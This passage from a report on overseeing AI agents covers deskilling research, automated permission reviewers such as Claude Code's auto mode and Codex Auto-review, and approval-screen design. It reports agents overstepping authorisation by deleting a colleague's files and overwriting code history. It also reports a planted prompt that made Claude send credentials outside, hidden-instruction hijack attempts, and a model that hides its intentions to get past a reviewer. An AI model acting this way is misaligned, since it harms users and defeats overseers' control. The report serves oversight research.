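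The 2014 study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers. Roughly every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills better. But less conscientious pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse, and a sample of 16 pilots is too small to be conclusive.

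### Doctors before and after AI

Unlike the pilot study, research on colonoscopy includes a before-and-after comparison. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still has to find whatever it misses.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from roughly the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after,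 a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

This was probably not a loss of skill, since doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it, which would make this mostly a problem of attention.

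The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the earlier period. That difference could be chance, but if the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would help explain the low rates both with and without AI.

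A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after it was removed. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

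Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unassisted work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would again suggest inattention more than lost skill. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced ones had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

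The timing can't fully explain the disagreement, because a Japanese study found no decline while AI was still in use. The study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), covered a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this result but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

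In a critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), other researchers pointed out that doctors in the rooms without AI had found more large adenomas, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths. If they are right, a steady overall detection rate is a poor guide to how well doctors find the growths that matter most.

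These studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to lose their skills rapidly and permanently. They can't rule out a slow loss, and they provide little evidence about people who learn the job with AI from the start.

### Skills that never form

In the experiment closest to that situation, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half got a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

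The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported the study. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of the work of reviewing what an agent has done. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

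The results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Requested code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
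| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. If the approach itself made the difference, learning took little extra time. People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything to the AI.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later. The assistant was also a chatbot running an older model, GPT-4o, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people think about a task while composing questions for a chatbot, and an agent requires fewer questions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

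*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several other experiments, which had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students a mathematics tutor based on GPT-4. The students did 48 percent better on practice problems with it but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. With a version that gave hints instead of solutions, they did no detectably worse on the exam than students who had no AI. Barcaui found that chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in a study of 211 people that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later.

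Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The experiments are small and specific, and the companies with records of millions of conversations don't test what their users can do without AI.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues made a stronger claim about agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that someone who mostly approves plans and skims results has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or doubt a conclusion. As these habits weaken, the person examines the next plan less carefully.

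They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals would reward agents for confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make the next user's job harder. This worry is reasonable, but they present it as a possibility, not a measured effect.

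Little of the evidence for the main claim concerns agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on older automation, chatbots and studies of writing, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. For agents, they rely largely on developers' own complaints and on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The developers interviewed took shortcuts when reviewing code, but they could have done so without having lost any skill. To establish that overseeing agents erodes people's skills, someone would have to test how well the same overseers catch errors before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the tasks by hand.

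The claim also covers tiredness and habituation, which need not reduce what a person knows. Only forgetting, or never learning, widens the competence gap. It is also unclear whether overseeing causes the harm. The pilots who kept their minds on the flight navigated better, and in *Looks Fine to Me* reviewers caught more defects after seeing how their first reviews had turned out. Overseeing with close attention and prompt feedback might even build skill. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that people can lose or fail to develop a skill when they hand over the work and stop following it.

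Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, studies of today's users may capture only a transition. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They add that reports of fading attention and thinking are already accumulating, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

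Their point about search engines is good, but it shows that overseeing agents is harder, not that doing it makes people worse at it. For the reasons above, the reports are weak evidence. The speed at which models change is a more serious problem for the objection, since a user who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next.

A stronger form of the objection is that some lost skills don't matter because no control requires them any more. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search. Forgetting where the brackets go harms a developer's ability to oversee far less than no longer being able to work out why a program gives the wrong total.

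### What aviation does to keep skills

Aviation combines selection, recurrent training and practice, and its experience gives some idea of what each can do for the overseers of agents.

Selection is the simplest approach. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to assign oversight only to people with the expertise to judge the output, as EU law will require for high-risk systems. This helps at first but doesn't keep anyone skilled. The 747 pilots were highly qualified and still lost track of where they were. Selection also needs a supply of qualified people. Fan cites economists who have modelled how automating entry-level tasks could remove the work juniors learn from. If that happened, companies would eventually have fewer experts to choose from.

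Regulators limit how long a pilot can go without flying. As Casner and colleagues explain, a pilot may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, as long as there are no passengers. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which demands more of the memory. These limits reflect how quickly different skills fade, but they don't address automation. The pilots in the study had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, but they hadn't been doing the navigating themselves. A company that judged its overseers by their hours with agents would likewise overlook whether they had been practicing the skills they need.

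Recurrent training should prepare operators for unfamiliar faults as well as familiar ones. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training rehearses a few familiar failures. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody knows about, and recommended teaching general strategies. Bainbridge added that it makes little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

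Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that was impossible. The practice has to include the thinking. Casner and colleagues doubt that pilots stay sharp by steering manually while a display shows them which way to steer. Similarly, a developer who types out a fix that an agent has worked out gets little practice at finding errors. Diagnosing one fault a week without the agent would be better practice, and the shop owner could add up one month's receipts by hand every quarter.

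People may not practice working without AI unless someone requires it. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter instructions. They were paid online workers who wanted to finish, as employees with deadlines do. The World Economic Forum's July 2026 opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that institutions should require practice without AI rather than rely on individuals' good intentions.

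Emergency drills are easier to run for agents than for aircraft, because a copy of a folder can serve as the simulator. The shop owner could set the agent to work on a copy of the receipts, tell it to start deleting, stop it once from the phone and once from the computer, check that nothing is still running, and restore a file. Summer Yue would probably have discovered OpenClaw's stop words in such a drill. The copy should be full-size, unlike Yue's toy inbox, and varying what goes wrong helps.

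### Knowledge, attention and cost

Drills and unassisted work should mainly improve knowledge, such as where the stop command is or what a normal total looks like. They seem less likely to improve attention, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. People do pay more attention while they work without automation. The pilots' minds were off the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 percent when they navigated themselves. But nothing in the study suggests that they stayed this attentive once the computer was back on, and Casner and colleagues question whether people can be taught to monitor better at all. Mitchell and colleagues propose training overseers to notice when their own attention is flagging. A company could test whether this training works by planting errors for overseers to find.

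The main drawback of practice is the time it takes. If 100 overseers at a company each work unassisted for an hour a week, the total is equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs. Some of that work is still useful, but a company that bought agents to save labour may resent the time spent, especially when the agents seldom fail. Bainbridge's argument implies that this is when practice matters most.

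Aviation-style training would be hard to extend to everyone who runs an agent. Giving each of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work a one-day course in classes of 20 would take about 8,750 instructors, each teaching 200 days in a year, and the users would then need refreshers. Airlines pay for their pilots' training and regulators can ground pilots who haven't had it, but nobody pays to train a shop owner who runs an agent or can stop one who is untrained.

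Makers could build some training into the product. Anthropic notes that Claude Code has a learning mode and ChatGPT a study mode, both meant to help users understand the work. These suit a junior developer who wants to learn, but the shop owner just wants the receipts sorted. A short drill during installation would probably reach more people. Each new user could stop a harmless practice run and restore a deleted file, which would take about three minutes. The owner would then know how to stop the agent and undo a deletion, but still couldn't judge a Python script in a permission prompt.

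## Handing approval to an automated reviewer

Makers of agents are increasingly handing permission decisions to an automated reviewer instead of teaching operators to judge the prompts. The argument is that operators rarely stop dangerous actions, an AI model stops most of them, and the decision should go to whichever stops more. On this view, the model should approve or block the agent's actions, and the operator should get a prompt only when the model keeps refusing.

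### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's automated reviewer is called auto mode. Suppose the shop owner turns it on and tells Claude to tidy the receipts folder. The software first applies any permission rules the owner has written. Read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder then go through without review, so Claude can list the receipts and write a summary. A command to delete every file whose name ends in "(1)" goes to the reviewer.

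The reviewer is a separate Claude model that works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking. If it flags the command, the model reasons through what the command would do and whether the user authorised it before deciding. The reviewer would probably block this command, because "tidy" doesn't clearly authorise the permanent deletion of files that existed before the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task, such as moving the suspected copies to another folder. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the owner gets permission prompts again.

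The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It withholds the results because files and web pages may contain hostile instructions. As a result, when the agent names a file the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found it in a listing or made it up.

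Anthropic tested both stages in March 2026. On 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, the fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4 percent. But in a separate set of 52 dangerous actions, the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. In signal detection terms, adding the slower check raised sensitivity from about 2.9 to 3.6, meaning the system better distinguished dangerous actions from safe ones, and raised the criterion from about −0.1 to 0.8, meaning it blocked less readily.

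In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the feature as an optional preview on the Team plan. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps on those plans. The October change matters more to people like the shop owner because it reaches apps that aren't just for programmers.

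OpenAI released a comparable product, Auto-review, for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox without review, and a separate agent judges requests to go outside it. In an illustration from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox and would otherwise have interrupted somebody. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. As of May, OpenAI still made the user the default reviewer.

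### What the testers added

In the experiment where 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command, Anthropic compared their answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands. The reviewer blocked 937 and the testers 143. Only the reviewer blocked 800 of them, and only the testers blocked six, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
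| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the automated reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. The reviewer alone would have stopped 89.0 percent, so the testers' approval would have added only about half a percentage point.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the reviewer allowed, where they were most needed. They blocked 5.2 percent of these, compared with 14.6 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked. If they had blocked both groups at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 allowed commands instead of six. Perhaps the commands that got past the reviewer also looked more ordinary to people, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

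The combined figure assumes that the testers would have behaved the same way with an automated reviewer. They might have relaxed, or they might have read more carefully if the reviewer had spared them the harmless prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the reviewer would have blocked in these sessions. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, though the March figure of 0.4 percent suggests that auto mode is far more selective.

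### Harm in real sessions

To see whether auto mode prevents damage in real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

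These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the figures are 6.3 percent for manual and 2.4 percent for auto mode. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though both modes caused serious harm equally often. Differences in flagging could also have hidden part of a real advantage for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions it flagged in either mode, so nobody outside the company can tell whether flagging distorted the comparison.

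Auto mode was also still optional in those months, and the people who had switched it on may have been more experienced or may have given their agents less access to live systems. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A fairer comparison would randomly assign new users to one mode or the other and check a random sample of all their sessions for harm.

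### Which people, and which dangers?

The testers are a reasonable stand-in for users who click through prompts, and the case for an automated reviewer is strong for those users. It is even stronger for people who switch off every check, because otherwise nothing would review the agent's actions. But Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

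No published test compares careful specialists with the reviewer on the same commands. People looking for trouble can certainly do better than 13.6 percent. Players of scalex.dev's browser game stopped about two-thirds of the threats, though many of these may have been easier or harder than Anthropic's. It is less clear how many people are that attentive at work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most careful code reviewers still often approved some actions without a close look, and developers who gave their agents more autonomy did so more often.

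The reviewer's 89 percent figure applies to commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. In the March test, the reviewer missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had denied them, so people do catch actions of this kind, though the test can't show how often.

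In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history. Anthropic has since changed the reviewing model and strengthened the system. The miss rate on artificial attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 percent, so the March figure may be out of date.

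Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed far more than in Anthropic's own test. A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each approved more than half of the actions that went too far, and stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. In more than nine cases out of ten, neither the request nor any tool result stated the limit that the agent had crossed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and it tried to delete a colleague's. An automated reviewer could not know such a limit unless somebody stated it, but the person who wrote the request might, which gives human approvers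 an advantage over any model.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that an automated reviewer, like a human one, can't see what a command will do if it judges only the text. Players of the browser game had this problem with "npm run analyze". Their system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the reviewer the effects. In their tests, this greatly reduced harm while blocking very few harmless commands.

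Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells Claude Code and advertises that teams using auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Outside firms ran several of the tests, but Anthropic commissioned them and published the results. None of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode, but similar attempts succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time with permission checks switched off, so there were very few successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

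Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops hidden instructions. He also notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. To its credit, Anthropic published auto mode's 17 percent miss rate and says the mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### The skills that operators still need

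With an automated reviewer, operators read far fewer commands, but they have to be better at stating limits. Yang and colleagues added to each request a sentence saying which files, jobs or other items the agent could change. The reviewers then caught most of the actions they had previously missed, and they blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with this sentence included, they attempted no actions outside the limits. But the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key. A real operator has to think of them in advance, and people who set permission rules often fail to do that.

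Anthropic says that in auto mode, telling Claude "you can force-push" does not lift a block on overwriting a shared copy of the code, because the user also has to name the branch (the particular version of the code). The reviewer follows a limit typed into the conversation, such as "don't push", but the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. To guarantee that an action is blocked, the operator has to write a permission rule.

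An operator who tries to restrict the agent further can accidentally loosen its restrictions. Operators can give the reviewer extra rules in ordinary English, but Anthropic warns that a custom list replaces the built-in one unless it includes a special marker. Someone who adds a rule to protect the payroll database but leaves out the marker loses the rules on the built-in list, such as the one against changing live systems without permission.

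Operators must also be careful about what they paste into a prompt, because the reviewer treats the user's words as authorisation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt sent login credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a reviewer has nothing unusual to detect when the instruction comes from the user.

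When auto mode falls back to prompting the operator, the action shown is the latest in a series that the reviewer has refused, which ought to make the operator suspicious. But according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so most of these prompts are probably false alarms, and operators may learn to approve them. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about agents in businesses, adds that the cases a system refers to people may be harder than the rest, so a company has to measure how well its staff handle those cases in particular. Yan's experiment shows the same need among ordinary users, who approved nearly half of the overreach that the automated review referred to them.

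Somebody also has to judge the reviewer. Claude Code lists the actions that the reviewer recently denied, so an operator can find harmless ones it blocked by mistake. Claude Code has no list of harmful actions that the reviewer allowed, because the software didn't detect that they were harmful. Operators who see only the mistaken blocks have more reason to loosen the settings than to tighten them.

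Large companies have a similar problem with the AI monitors that check agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Even if those 50 were a random sample and all were harmless, as many as 6 percent of the flagged transcripts, or 6,000 a week, could still contain real problems.

### Keeping a person for high-stakes actions

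A deployer can use an automated reviewer for most actions and still require a person's approval for a few. Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes Claude makes to live systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes permanently requiring human authorisation for irreversible, far-reaching actions when a mistake would do more harm than the agent's record can justify.

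A reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten may be good enough when the owner can restore a file from a backup, but not when the action would erase the only copy of the accounts. The owner may also know things the reviewer doesn't, such as which files the accountant still needs. A person who gets only a few requests can also spend longer on each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human approver who tires with every request, and finds that safety is highest when the system refers only some actions to that person. If the testers in Anthropic's experiment had stopped half of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, the combined catch rate would have been 94.5 percent.

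The main objection, Bainbridge's irony, is that people who rarely approve anything get no practice for the difficult requests that still reach them. In OpenAI's illustration, three of 10,000 actions required a decision from the user. At that rate, someone whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would face such a decision about twice a week, and a dangerous request much less often. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends setting aside practice time for the people on an escalation list, since being listed does not keep them skilled.

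Lack of practice matters most when the operator sees only the requests that the automated reviewer refuses, because those are unpredictable and often technical. It matters less when the operator has chosen in advance which kinds of action to approve personally, such as payments and emails to customers. Anthropic's earlier finding that 0.8 percent of agent actions were irreversible implies that an operator who chose to see only those would get two or three prompts in a run of 300 actions. That is few enough to read carefully but still keeps the operator in practice. The shop owner can tell whether an email should go to the accountant without understanding the command that sends it. However, the software has to recognise which actions belong to the chosen kinds, and Yan's system sometimes failed to.

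When a decision requires expertise the typical user lacks, Anthropic recommends a fixed boundary that neither the user nor a reviewer can make exceptions to. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has selected. This would protect the shop owner's other files even if the owner and the reviewer both made a mistake, but the agent could still damage the receipts, because the job requires access to them.

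## Designing and testing controls for their actual operators

Most controls work only as well as the people who operate them, though a virtual machine confines an agent the same way no matter who uses it. A deployer should therefore judge each control by how well its actual operators perform with it. If the people who see a permission prompt stop 14 percent of dangerous actions, the deployer should count on the prompt to stop 14 percent, even if an attentive expert would have stopped 90 percent. The deployer can then improve the control until the same people do better with it, or rely on it less and add another safeguard.

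### Changing the control before training the operator

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, because a tired nurse or a frightened patient may have to operate a pump correctly. The US Food and Drug Administration advises them to remove a hazard by design if they can, such as by using a connector that can't fit the wrong component. Guards and alarms are the next best choice. Warnings and training come last, because users have to remember them or look them up, and what they learn in training fades.

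Agent designers have several ways to follow the same order of preference:

| Design move | Example for the shop owner | Gap it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow defaults | The agent can use one folder, and only until the task ends | Setting rules | Some tasks need wider access |
| Reversible actions | Deleted files stay in a holding folder for 30 days | Undoing damage | Nobody can recall an email once someone has read it |
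| Approval of a plan or batch | One list of 40 files needs one decision | Staying attentive | One careless click approves more |
| Description of consequences | "Twelve of these receipts have no other copy" | Understanding requests | The description may be wrong |
| Stop control outside the conversation | A button on the phone ends the process | Intervening | It doesn't repair anything |
| Referral to a qualified person | A bookkeeper approves large payments | Missing expertise | Somebody qualified has to be available |

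Narrow defaults matter because people who write their own rules tend to write weak ones. The technology for enforcing defaults is still immature. None of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed fully combined low effort for the user, formally precise rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement.

A missed error does less harm when the action can be undone. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues also tested a file system that let a coding agent undo its own changes. The agent did so in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those 66 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. Undo evidently works when it is used, though the agent may have used it mainly where the damage was easiest to see. A person would also have to notice the damage. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make clearer which actions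 are reversible. Operators could then focus on the irreversible ones.

Approving a plan or a batch reduces the number of decisions, but someone still has to choose when the agent should ask for approval. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) began with a pilot study of eight people using agents such as Manus and ChatGPT's agent mode. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were unsure when to look, even when they could take over at any moment. When a result was wrong, participants typically searched the agent's steps for the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything that followed.

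Checking an agent's work takes time, but catching errors early can reduce how much has to be redone. Suppose a task has 30 steps and each has a 3 percent chance of going wrong. With one check at the end, there is a 60 percent chance that something needs redoing, possibly from the first step. With a check after every tenth step, the agent never has to redo more than ten steps, provided the user spots the error at the check. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, 81 percent preferred its intermediate checks to a single final one, and tasks took 13.5 percent less time. These results don't show how well people would catch a dangerous step.

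The evidence for describing consequences is stronger. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fullest prompt more than halved the approval of dangerous requests. Hossain and colleagues warn, however, that people must then trust the description too, and that somebody still needs to test whether they notice when it is wrong. They recommend linking every statement to the recorded events behind it, marking where evidence is missing, and referring unclear cases to a person. When their software could see only part of what an agent had done, blocking every unclear case cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 77 percent.

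Such referrals help only if the recipient has more relevant knowledge than the software. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent refer a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. That would miss mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. A company can also refer decisions by subject, sending payments to a bookkeeper and database changes to an engineer, but the shop owner may have nobody to ask except the accountant, who charges by the hour.

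A stop control has to work even when the model fails to follow the operator's orders, as OpenClaw failed to follow the ones Summer Yue typed. It also has to be on the device the operator is likely to be holding.

### A display that raised confidence

A better view of an agent's work does not necessarily help reviewers find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies that used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

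In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the steps, and 65 percent of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks weren't matched for difficulty, so the gap may be misleading. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process. Plan approval calls for similar caution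 because a sensible plan can make a badly executed task look sound. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which involving users in planning did not help them trust an agent appropriately.

For the last study they built the checklist into the agent's log, with links to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts of errors caught and correct answers rejected below follow from the published averages:

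| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They probably found errors faster, although the 95 percent confidence interval includes no change. The clearest effect was that people became as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a correct one. With the old display, they had been noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer, so a low confidence rating could have served as a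 signal to look again.

The researchers suspect that green tick marks may have contributed. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own log, so any requirement wrongly logged as met had a tick beside it. Hossain and colleagues' software avoids this by recording what the agent does instead of relying on what it reports. That may be why their display improved decisions and the browser study's didn't, but the studies also differed in their tasks and participants. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the browser study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. All its participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before.

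### Making people reason before they accept

Designers can also require people to think before they accept an AI system's work, a technique known as cognitive forcing. Mitchell and colleagues want agent developers to add this kind of friction at strategic points.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the technique on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI system that was right three-quarters of the time made suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced an obstacle, such as a wait that gave them time to form their own view.

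When the system was wrong, people given simple explanations correctly identified the ingredient to replace in 8 percent of their answers, compared with 27 percent for people with cognitive forcing and 49 percent for people with no AI help. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the questions, including those where the advice was good, forcing made no real difference (57 percent against 56), presumably because people rejected some good advice along with the bad.

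Participants found the systems with forcing more complex and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), though the difference in keenness could be chance. The more people liked a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a company that chose an approval screen by user ratings might end up with the one that people trust too readily. The benefit of forcing was also uneven. When the system was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole replacement right 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without it. For everyone else, the rise from 3 to 6 percent could be chance.

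*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to plans like those that agents present for approval. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and the rest got no questions.

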